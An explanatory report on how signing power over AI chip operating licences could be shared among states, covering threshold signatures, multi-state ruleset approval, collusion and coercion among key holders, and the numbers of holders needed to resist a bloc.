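# Collusion, Coercion and Capture among Holders of Shared AI Chip Keys

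## How chip licences work and how control of them can be shared

An operating licence for an AI chip is a signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip stops or limits its work. Researchers have proposed building such licences into the processors used to train and run advanced AI, so that a regulator or the parties to a treaty could withhold computing power from anyone who broke the rules. Whoever controlled the signatures could also shut down a rival's data centres. Some proposals therefore split the signing power among several states, institutions or people, known as key holders, and make a signature valid only when enough of them take part.

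That arrangement protects chip owners only while the key holders decide independently. If enough of them act together, whether out of friendship, greed or fear, they have the same control as a single party holding the whole key. No government or company operates such a system, so most evidence about how its key holders would behave comes from other institutions that share control of something valuable, such as blockchain networks. Some of that evidence applies better than the rest.

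### Why chips are a point of control

The relevant chips are AI accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example in the literature. AI developers also need data and algorithms, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can copy those and send them around the world, while a seller can withhold a chip, which is a physical object. A few firms dominate the supply chain: Nvidia in design, TSMC of Taiwan in fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML in the machines that print the circuits. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave phones and cars almost unaffected.

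In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility survey of twenty mechanisms, Ansari (2026) adds that large training runs draw enough electricity for outsiders to detect them, and that regulators can count the operations a chip performs. Ansari also lists reasons why this leverage may shrink. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same hardware. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. Chip manufacturing may also become less concentrated. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. Chips sold before the controls are ready would have no lock.

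### One licence from issue to lockdown

Licences depend on public-key signatures. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that message. If someone alters even one character of the message, the check fails. If the keys are long enough, nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public one. A chip needs only the public key to check licences, so an attacker who takes the chip apart won't find the key needed to forge one.

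In the most detailed circuit design that Ansari describes, by the researcher James Petrie, each chip in a data centre generates a nonce (a random number used only once) when its current permission has nearly run out. The data centre's operator sends the nonce to the licensing authority, along with any evidence of good conduct that the rules require. If the authority agrees, it signs a licence tied to that nonce, and the operator loads the licence onto the chip. A small circuit on the chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired into permanent memory. Because the nonce changes with every request, the operator cannot reuse an old licence or copy one from another chip.

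A valid licence tops up the chip's usage allowance, which falls with each computation. The chip counts computations so that it does not have to rely on a clock, which its owner might tamper with. The operator asks for a renewal before the allowance runs out. If the allowance reaches zero, the circuit halts the logic it guards, causing faults that make the chip useless.

Petrie would spread thousands of these circuits across the chip, each able to halt its own piece of logic. Each circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The redundancy makes the lock harder to remove, though Ansari notes that every circuit is physically exposed, with no single enclosure protecting them all.

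An expired licence need not disable a chip completely. Under the "offline licensing" scheme proposed by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, the chip would fall back to 1% of its performance. Some of the technology for licensing is already in chips on sale. Nvidia's H100 carries identity keys fused in at manufacture, accepts only signed firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip), and can prove its configuration to a remote party. Nvidia built these features for customers who share cloud computers. A licence would have to withstand a hostile state that has the chip in a laboratory, and Ansari judges that this still requires research and development.

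### Splitting the signing key

If one authority holds the private key, it alone decides which chips run. Giving every member of a group a copy is worse, because each member could then sign licences alone. Cutting the key into pieces also fails, because losing one piece destroys the key and every piece reveals part of it.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems. It gives each of n holders a share of the secret. Any k shares are enough to recover the secret, but fewer than k give no information about it. This rule is called a "k of n" threshold, and a group of holders large enough to meet it is called a quorum.

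The simplest case uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. In this example, the threshold is 2 of 3, the secret is 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x. The three holders receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. If holders 1 and 3 meet, they can work out that the value changes by −5 over two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Subtracting the slope from the value at x = 1 gives the value at x = 0, which is the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Holder 1 alone knows only the value 10, and exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 10, so holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from that share. For a threshold of three the dealer uses a parabola, and for a threshold of k, a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real keys are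 numbers with nearly eighty digits.

Shamir's method alone is a poor fit for chip licences, because the dealer holds the whole key at the start, and whoever combines the shares to sign a licence also holds it. Either could keep a copy and issue licences alone from then on.

Threshold signatures let holders create a key and sign with it without ever assembling the whole key in one place. To create the key, each holder picks a random secret and deals shares of it to the others. Each holder then adds up the shares they received, and the total is their share of the combined key. To sign, each holder computes a partial signature, and the partial signatures add up to a complete one.

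The addition works most simply in Claus Schnorr's signature scheme, where the core of a signature is the number r + c·x. Here x is the private key, r is a fresh random number, and c is a number computed from the message and from a public value that fixes r. Shamir's shares also recombine by addition. In the example above, holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares, 10 and 5, by the fixed weights 7 and 5. The sum is 7·10 + 5·5 = 95, which is 7 modulo 11, the private key. Suppose c is 2 and the two holders choose the random numbers 4 and 8. Holder 1 publishes 4 + 2·7·10, which is 1 modulo 11, and holder 3 publishes 8 + 2·5·5, which is 3. These add up to 4. A signer with the whole key and the combined random number 12 would get the same result, because 12 + 2·7 = 26, which is also 4 modulo 11. The random numbers hide the shares, so neither holder learns the other's.

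Petrie's circuit checks signatures of a different standard, ECDSA. Its formula makes joint signing more laborious, but cryptographers have working protocols for it. Either way, the holders produce one ordinary signature, and the chip needs only one public key to check it, however many holders there are. A designer could instead make the chip require several separate signatures and count them, but this would take more keys and more circuitry.

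The mathematics of a k-of-n scheme guarantees that fewer than k holders cannot sign. It does not stop k holders from signing something they should not, or stop holders from refusing to sign. Any n − k + 1 holders form a blocking group, because they can prevent every valid signature by withholding their shares.

### Four powers, and what refusal does

A signing key can give its holders four powers, and a designer may assign these powers to different groups or set a different threshold for each.

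Issuing a licence allows a chip to run, including one that the rules should have kept idle. Refusing a licence denies that permission, whether to a violator or a competitor. Changing the ruleset, the signed rules in a chip's firmware that determine which computations it will run, affects every chip that accepts the new version, so a quorum with this power could exempt its own members or ban a rival's work. If the rules have their own expiry date, extending them means signing the same rules again for a further period. A group that can refuse the extension can demand concessions each time that date approaches.

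How much harm a refusal to sign does depends on what the chips do without a signature. Suppose there are seven key holders and five must sign any renewal or stop order, so any three can block it. If licences lapse unless renewed, three holders can shut the chips down by refusing to sign. If the chips run until ordered to stop, three holders can keep them running in the same way. Someone who bribed three holders could therefore force a shutdown under the first design or prevent one under the second. A war or cyberattack that put three holders out of reach would also halt all the chips with lapsing licences as those licences ran out, and would leave no way to order the other kind to stop.

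Lapsing licences suit an agreement whose members fear a violator more than an interruption. They are also harder to evade, because an owner who isolates a chip can keep a stop order from reaching it but cannot produce a renewal. However, honest owners depend on a quorum's continued willingness to renew. A blocking group can stop chips on one-week licences within a week. Extending the licences to a year allows time to negotiate, but also lets a violator keep running for most of that year.

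Designers face the same choice with rulesets. If the rules stay in force until a quorum changes them, a blocking group can prevent changes but can't end the rules. If the rules expire unless a quorum renews them, a blocking group can end them by refusing to renew, so the designers must decide in advance whether the chips will then stop, fall back to an older set of rules or run without any.

### What exists so far

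Ansari rates multiparty control "speculative", the lowest of four grades of readiness, and reports that no one has built a prototype. In some proposals, a large training run starts only once every party has signed. In the most developed proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a chip's operating licence needs the approval of all or a majority of a defined set of governments. Ansari lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, how to choose the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. Engineers can plausibly answer most of these, since threshold signatures are a working technology, but choosing the signatories is not mainly an engineering problem. Ansari expects many states to reject any single authority with the power to disable chips remotely, and finds that schemes to spread that power among independent jurisdictions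 still lack detailed designs.

Proposed legislation is more modest. The US Chip Security Act would require exporters to make sure that advanced AI chips sent abroad have not reached forbidden destinations. Its original text (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) included a duty to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises this version for treating inspections as one of about four options and for not requiring them at short notice. The other options include attestations by trusted companies and "pings", signals whose travel time shows roughly where a chip is.

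In early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) reported in July that it would join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence package. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, and the final text was due within days.

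Supporters and critics have both overstated what the Chip Security Act would do about remote disablement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in its favour, says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The wording is weaker in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, filed in June, under which nothing "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch. The clause therefore gives the Secretary of Commerce no duty to require a kill switch, but it does not ban one. A neighbouring clause preserves the Secretary's other powers under export-control law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that the bill would have the Commerce Department assess further mechanisms, including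 performance degradation or a kill switch, but assessing these mechanisms would not mean requiring them.

As worded in June, the Act neither requires nor forbids disabling chips remotely. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, and it gives enforcement to a single national authority, so it does not test shared control.

### Five ways sharing can fail

Collusion occurs when enough key holders agree to sign, or to refuse, for their own advantage. Correlated loyalties can produce the same result without any agreement, because allies, or clients of the same patron, are likely to fail or defect together. Bribery changes a holder's decision through cash, aid or favours elsewhere. Coercion forces a holder to sign or refuse by threatening harm, and a great power can threaten the most harm. In capture, the firms that a key-holding body oversees slowly and lastingly shift its decisions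 toward their own interests.

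## The main published design for control by several states

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed account so far of how several states could jointly control the rules on AI chips. Petrie also designed the licence circuit described above, but this scheme uses different hardware. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which blocks any computation that the ruleset forbids. For example, it might block the training of a very large model that had not passed certain safety tests. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a tamper response erases the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

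### How the rules change

Aarne and Petrie would let a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, change the ruleset. The manufacturer loads each approver's public key into the guarantee processor during assembly. A chip accepts a new ruleset only if every approver has signed it, so each approver has a veto. Every ruleset also expires, perhaps after three months, and the chip then locks down until its owner installs a newer version. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement in time, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ruleset.

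*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion report, includes pseudocode for checking the signatures. The chip counts separate signatures from a list of authorised signers, instead of checking one threshold signature, and accepts the update when the count reaches k. It ignores duplicates and signatures from anyone not on the list. Setting k equal to n, the number of authorised signers, gives every signer a veto. Designers could also set different requirements for different updates, such as a supermajority to replace the whole firmware and a smaller majority to adjust one number within an agreed range.

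The expiry date exists because owners have little reason to install stricter rules voluntarily. Other states could instead demand attestation, a signed report from the chip of which version it is running, and threaten to retaliate against anyone who falls behind. But if chips can return to older versions, an owner can install the new rules, produce the report and then switch back. If chips can't go back, a state can delay its own update until its rivals have installed theirs, and for a while it alone can do what the new rules prohibit. Expiry limits that delay, but with a three-month lifetime an owner can still ignore a new restriction for up to three months. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month for the first versions, when bugs are most likely, and longer ones as the firmware matures.

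### Why each approver has a veto

Letting a supermajority change the rules instead would allow it to target a minority. If five states had one vote each and four votes were enough, four states could sign a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by the fifth. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might do this over a political dispute, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. The ruleset would not have to mention the fifth state, and nobody has a reliable way to ensure that rules are neutral.

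A state is safe from such a bloc only if it has enough votes to form a blocking group alone. Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, which is one too few. They expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block alone, which would in effect make them approvers. Smaller states could share a single approver's seat. Large companies might also have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

The drawback of the veto is that a new restriction has to wait for the approver least worried about AI. Suppose three approvers would ban a kind of training run once they put the risk of disaster at 1%, 5% and 20% respectively. The ban would take effect only when the estimated risk reached 20%. A fourth approver could raise that threshold but not lower it, and would probably slow the negotiations. Aarne and Petrie see the difficulty of making changes as a protection, because new rules then reflect a real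 consensus about danger rather than one group's politics. They also give the opposing case, that a supermajority able to overrule a single state could stop that state from accumulating too much power, and that governments might agree to such a rule if none of them knew who would be outvoted.

The most risk-tolerant approver has this influence only over new restrictions. Loosening a rule requires the consent of the most cautious approver. If renewing the rules also required unanimity, the most cautious approver could stop every chip by refusing to sign.

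### Holding the system hostage

Some people might want each approver to have a veto. Aarne and Petrie set out the argument that AI development should continue only while every major party consents, because it could affect all of humanity. They think a veto would be more practical if it applied to chips used for research and development, with separate rules for chips running existing AI systems.

An approver could threaten a general lockdown to extract concessions that have nothing to do with safety. This danger is greatest if the approver has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because they would keep working while everyone else's stopped.

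The extension rule is meant to prevent this. If one approver's signature can extend the current ruleset, a lockdown happens only when all of them refuse. If an extension needs a majority, a smaller group can cause a lockdown. With three approvers and a threshold of two, for example, any two can refuse together and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some would welcome this leverage, since a group could use it to insist on more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

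An extension keeps the chips running, but under the old rules. The state that has broken its own restrictions can still veto any new firmware, including a version that would repair the flaw or release the other states from the ruleset. Its rivals would remain bound by limits that it ignores. They could make new chips without guarantee processors, but only gradually. According to Aarne and Petrie, even the possibility of this disadvantage could make the agreement unacceptable to many important states. A supermajority rule would let the others outvote that state, but it would also bring back the risk of a bloc acting against one member.

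### Extending old rules in secret

A low threshold for extensions also makes it easier to evade a stricter ruleset. Suppose new evidence of danger persuades all the approvers to sign one. If one signature is enough for an extension, any approver can secretly extend the old ruleset and keep using it in some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a stricter version exists.

No threshold protects fully against both secret extensions and coercion. Raising it means that a cheating approver needs accomplices, but it also makes it easier to coerce the others by threatening a lockdown. With three approvers, raising the threshold from one to three means that a secret extension takes three approvers instead of one, but a single approver can then force a lockdown that previously took all three.

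Attestation could expose some of the cheating. Chips would report their firmware version remotely and refuse to return to an older one after updating. However, a state could move some of its chips to a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit. If each chip also needed its own operating licence, the other states could restore confidence by making sure nobody licensed the missing chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that this is hard to verify. It is harder to prove that no licence exists than to prove that one was issued, which only requires showing the licence.

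Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor. This device would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed, keep a record, and would not sign two conflicting rulesets or extensions. This would prevent an approver from endorsing the new rules publicly while extending the old ones in private. They leave the details to future research, and the idea has at least two weaknesses. First, Petrie and Aarne expect that proving an approver had not signed something would require evidence from every device holding its key, so one undeclared copy would defeat the scheme. Second, the approver would presumably keep the signing device on its own territory, and a state that could break the enclosures around its AI chips might also be able to break the device's enclosure.

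### Limits set in advance

The remedies so far are meant to control who signs and when. Designers could also limit the harm that a signature, or a refusal to sign, can do.

A baseline ruleset is a permanent set of permissions that a chip falls back on when its current rules expire. It might allow any computation on a small cluster of chips whose outside connection is too slow for it to work as part of a larger cluster. It might also allow workloads that the authorities had irrevocably approved, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. They think the extension rule might be unnecessary if the baseline covered most uses other than research and development, because the expiry of a ruleset would then do much less damage.

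The idea was more central to an earlier version of the scheme. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed that any k of n parties could change the rules, but that chips could always return to a permanently approved version, which might limit only the size of clusters. A bloc could then write harsh rules, but an owner could avoid them by switching back to that version.

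This permanent fallback, the baseline ruleset, has drawbacks. Nobody can force owners to update it, so any security flaw or loophole in it may stay open. Petrie and Aarne also find it hard to decide how permissive it should be, because a generous baseline leaves the current rules little to control, while a very restrictive one hardly protects anyone. A model that looked safe when the authorities approved it could later turn out to be dangerous. A major state would probably still refuse to join if a bloc could shut it out of frontier research indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne also expect that early versions of the hardware could not support a baseline ruleset.

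A ruleset could also restrict later rulesets. The chip would reject certain kinds of update however many approvers signed them, which could protect a minority even under a k-of-n rule. Putting the restriction into code is difficult. A chip can check a limit on the number of computations, but "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" has no precise technical meaning.

One such restriction, a ratchet that allows the rules only to become more permissive, is comparatively easy to build. Designers could make updates voluntary, since owners would install only the versions that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would prevent a bloc from tightening the rules against a rival, but it would also prevent anyone from tightening them in response to new evidence of danger, or from making owners fix a flaw in the original firmware. Aarne and Petrie suggest a ratchet could be useful after a major AI accident.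 Governments might begin by banning every computation above a moderate size, then add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. Even then, better algorithms could eventually make computations below the limit dangerous.

### Licences that any major state can issue

A ruleset generally treats all chips alike, but an authority can refuse an operating licence to a particular owner. To reduce the scope for abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of a set of major states could be enough. An owner refused by one government could then apply to another, and the owner's chips would be disabled only if all of those states refused.

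If a licence from any one government were enough, it would be very difficult to coerce chip owners by withholding licences. Refusing a licence would also be a weak penalty, because a violator would need only one friendly government. If some chips went missing, every state in the set would have to show that it had not licensed them. If all or a majority of the governments had to sign each licence, as Petrie and colleagues also suggest, a violator would need the support of many governments, but a few hostile ones could shut down an honest owner.

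The same chips could require every approver's signature for a new ruleset but only one state's signature for a licence. No state acting alone could then impose new rules or switch off a rival's chips. However, a state that had broken its own restrictions could still block a repair.

### Vetoes over individual projects

Other proposals would have the parties vote on particular uses of AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an early version with two hypothetical organisations, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute. If Alpha is worried about the risks Beta might take with a new AI technology, it can offer Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of that technology in return for similar control over Beta's.

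Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, extend the idea to larger groups, whose members would cast digital "votes" and "vetoes" on how large amounts of computing power are used. They call the proposal speculative and say only extreme scenarios may justify it. Within a country, the voters might include regulators and independent auditors. These voters would need to know enough about a training run to judge its risks, but some details could be commercially sensitive. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, might solve part of this problem.

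In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that includes multiparty control. Every party would have to approve each large training run, which Belfield calls "akin to distributing a veto". The requirement would also discourage smuggling, since a stolen chip would be of little use without approval.

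A refusal under Belfield's proposal stops one training run, whereas a refusal to renew the rules in Aarne and Petrie's scheme can threaten every chip. Belfield's veto does less damage but may be more tempting to use, because a state could block a rival's project and continue its own, at least until the rival retaliated. A harsh general rule, by contrast, often restricts the states that wrote it. Belfield's outline also has no equivalent of the extension rule, so a party that failed to respond would block the run.

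Belfield doubts that the United States would share decisions equally with its allies in a joint project to build advanced AI. He considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by funding, and warns that each risks gridlock or the US government being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would make the decisions and notify or consult the others. A government that refused to be outvoted in a joint project would probably also object to being outvoted in a licensing system.

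States could also avoid a shared key. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each state could lock its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, with no way to undo the commitment early, if the others did the same. The states could take turns committing some of their chips at each step. They could also promise to renew well before the deadline, so that the others would have some warning if a state planned to leave. This arrangement would prevent a bloc from imposing rules on an unwilling state, but nobody could make a state renew.

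### Changing who holds the keys

Chips may outlast the political arrangement that first governed them. Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), says in the talk *flexHEG* that the hardware should therefore have "a quorum to change the quorum", a procedure for changing who can approve updates. This would let one state or a small group start the system and admit others later without manufacturing new chips.

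Dalrymple also requires that the key holders be able to block prohibited computations even if the chip's owner has secret help from a foreign government. They should not be able to spy on the owner or shut down a chip under an undisclosed policy. They should be able to rule out certain future policies irreversibly, so that their promises are credible. Dalrymple would also like rules to be updatable about every ten minutes, to allow a response to an AI emergency. That is hard to reconcile with a veto for every approver, since governments rarely agree that quickly. A fast response would probably need a smaller group with authority to act at once, which would also let that group misuse its power quickly.

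Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change both the list of signers and the number of signatures required. If any five of seven key holders can sign any update, including one that changes the membership, five who agree once can expel the other two, who then have no say even if the five later disagree. Giving every key holder a veto prevents this, but also lets one that has broken the rules block its own removal. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues listed the implications of changing the voters as an open question.

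### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to ask whether states that joined an agreement on AI would keep to it. In the model, two rival states or blocs each choose to comply or to defect by secretly breaking the rules. When one discovers that the other has defected, it abandons the agreement too, and they race to develop the most powerful AI.

Keeping the agreement has a value of 1 for each side. U(W) is the value of winning the race, measured on the same scale. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI. P(W|D) is the probability that the side that defects first wins, assuming there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. Defecting therefore does not pay as long as

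U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. A state would then need at least a 74% chance of winning for defection to be worthwhile, because 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) is about 0.74. They think chips that can prove how their owners use them could reveal cheating early enough to keep the chance of winning below that.

The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. The table shows the limit on P(W|D) for other values, calculated from the same formula.

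| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 0.05 | P(doom) = 0.10 | P(doom) = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

If neither of two evenly matched rivals had a head start, each would have a 50% chance of winning the race, so defection is worthwhile even without a head start when the limit is below 0.5. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the limit falls below 0.5 once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as the agreement. The choice of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. Aarne and Petrie estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for a state content with its present position.

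Aarne and Petrie's figure for P(doom) is 10%. It draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use 10% because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous and the survey probably left out lesser catastrophes. In practice, the relevant risk is the one governments perceive, and they may not share the researchers' view.

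If P(doom) is high enough, defection is never worthwhile, even for a state certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U(W), but their own formula gives 1 − 1/U(W). The two are equal when U(W) is 2, but when U(W) is 3, the correct threshold is 67%, not 33%. A state that badly wants to win is therefore harder to deter than the paper suggests.

The authors acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing had a value of 0.3, for instance, the limit in their main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68, because a defector would lose less if its gamble failed.

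The model also implies a disadvantage of shared control of rulesets. If states only verify each other's conduct, a state that discovers cheating can respond immediately because its own chips are unrestricted. Under a shared ruleset, its chips remain restricted until it finds a way around the rules or the approvers release them. The first defector therefore has longer to build a lead, so P(W|D) is higher. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. The exception is when even a brief violation could be catastrophic or decisive, because only a ruleset prevents the violation itself.

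The model has only two players, so it leaves out blocs of key holders. It has no third party for two states to turn against, or for a rival to bribe or threaten into signing. It also counts only rule-breaking as defection. If four of the five approvers used an agreed supermajority rule to cripple the fifth's chips, the model would not count that as defection.

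## How many holders it takes to misuse, block or split the system

Much of what key holders can do together against the rest can be worked out by counting them. As before, any k of the n key holders can produce a valid signature. A bloc is any set of key holders that act as one, for whatever reason, and b is the size of the largest bloc that the designers want to withstand.

The examples from here on use an imaginary system in which the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, the Netherlands, China, India and Brazil each hold one of seven keys. The list is not a forecast. The first four are allies or close partners, so most examples treat them as the bloc, though how likely they are to fail together is a separate question.

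### Signing and blocking

A bloc can sign alone if b is at least k. It can block every signature if the holders outside it number fewer than k, which happens when b is at least n − k + 1. To prevent both, k has to be larger than the bloc, but small enough for everyone else to reach it without the bloc's help:

b + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − b.

A threshold k can meet both limits only if n ≥ 2b + 1, so the bloc has to be a minority. Shoup (2000), in *Practical Threshold Signatures*, sets the same two limits for a signature scheme in which an attacker controls some of the signers. He adds that a valid signature then proves that at least k − b signers outside the attacker's control agreed to it. If five of seven holders must sign and the bloc has two members, at least three holders outside the bloc must have agreed to every signature.

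The bloc of four fails this test at every threshold. k must be at least 5 to stop the bloc from signing alone, but at most 3 to stop it from blocking. At k = 4 the bloc can do both, and the other three holders can do neither. Two more keys would solve the problem if independent states held them. With nine keys and k = 5, the bloc is one signature short, and the other five holders can sign without it. If either new holder sided with the bloc, the bloc would have five of the nine keys and full control.

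| Signatures needed, k (of 7) | Fewest holders who can block | Largest bloc that can neither sign nor block | Fewest holders that two quorums share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The "+ 1" in the blocking formula matters when states negotiate for votes. If five of seven holders must sign, a state relying on Aarne and Petrie's figure of n − k might settle for two votes. The other five holders could then sign without it, so it would need a third vote to block them.

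When states have several votes each, the formulas apply to votes instead of holders. Aarne and Petrie say a state could divide its votes among independent representatives, but they expect governments to make their representatives vote together. A state with three votes is therefore best treated as a bloc of three.

### Two valid rulesets at once

A bloc that is too small to sign alone may still get two conflicting rulesets signed. With seven keys and k = 5, a bloc of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan could sign a strict ruleset with the Netherlands and China, then a lenient one with India and Brazil. Both would have five signatures, so chips would accept either. The other four holders would each have signed once, and unless they told each other what they had signed, each would think its version was the only one. The bloc could then run the lenient rules in its own data centres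 and send everyone else the strict ones.

Larger quorums prevent this because they have to overlap. Two quorums contain 2k signatures between them, and only n holders can supply them, so at least 2k − n holders must have signed both. Assume that nobody outside the bloc would sign two conflicting rulesets. The trick then works only if the whole overlap can come from the bloc, and it fails if

2k − n ≥ b + 1.

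The system must also be able to sign without the bloc, so k can be at most n − b. Substituting that limit into the inequality gives n + b + 1 ≤ 2n − 2b, or n ≥ 3b + 1. For a bloc of two, the system therefore needs at least seven keys, and with seven, k must be 5.

A bare majority gives little protection against splitting. When four of seven holders must sign, two quorums may have only one holder in common, so a single cheat can sign one ruleset with three of the others and a second ruleset with the remaining three. Nine keys with k = 5 have the same weakness. Preventing the bloc of four from misusing, blocking or splitting the system would take thirteen keys, with nine required to sign. If k is half of n or less, the system can split without anyone cheating, because, as *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019) points out, two quorums can then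 have no members in common.

### Why computer networks need the same number

The number 3b + 1 comes from research on Byzantine fault tolerance, a computer network's ability to keep working when some of its machines misbehave in arbitrary ways, such as sending different messages to different recipients. The name comes from a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which several generals must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors. Three generals can't cope with even one traitor. If the commander tells a lieutenant to attack and the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat, the first lieutenant can't tell which of the two is lying. The paper proves that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

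That proof is for unsigned messages. If the generals can sign their orders, Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal ones can agree despite any number of traitors, because the lieutenants can compare orders and catch a commander who signed two different ones. Rulesets are signed, but the larger number may still be necessary because this comparison works only if messages reliably arrive in time. According to results collected in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a network can tolerate fewer than half its machines misbehaving if message delays have a known limit that always holds, but fewer than a third if delays are only partly predictable.

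*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why a network needs more than 3f machines to tolerate f faulty ones. A network of n machines has to be able to proceed after hearing from n − f of them, since the faulty ones may never answer. But the silent machines may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the answers received may be false. The n − 2f honest answers must still outnumber the f false ones, so n must be more than 3f. In a network of 3f + 1 machines, as *Odontoceti* (2025) explains, any two quorums of 2f + 1 share at least f + 1 machines, so at least one honest machine belongs to both.

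Chips are in a worse position than slow machines, because the owner of a sealed data centre may belong to the bloc and can keep the other ruleset from ever arriving. Malkhi and Reiter's *Byzantine Quorum Systems* is the closest analysis. It considers several servers that store copies of signed certificates. A dishonest server cannot alter a certificate without detection, but it can withhold the news that someone has revoked it, much as a cheating state would withhold a stricter ruleset. Malkhi and Reiter find that the servers can reliably pass on updates only if n is more than 3f, even though every item is signed.

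The analogy is limited because an honest machine follows its program, while states loyal to the agreement may sincerely disagree about which rules to sign. The formulas guarantee that there are enough independent holders to reach k signatures without the bloc, but those holders may not agree on a ruleset.

### Signing devices and extensions

If the signing devices that Aarne and Petrie propose worked, they would stop even the bloc's own members from signing twice. Two quorums would then need only one holder in common, and the bloc of four could not misuse, block or split a system with nine keys and k = 5. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) similarly requires, for computers with tamper-proof counters, that any two quorums share at least one machine that the attacker has not fully taken over.

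If the bloc has broken c of its devices, the overlap must be at least c + 1, and the system needs 2b + c + 1 keys. For the bloc of four (b = 4), that means nine keys if it has broken none of its devices, ten if it has broken one, and thirteen if it has broken all four. A state confident in the devices could therefore accept fewer key holders.

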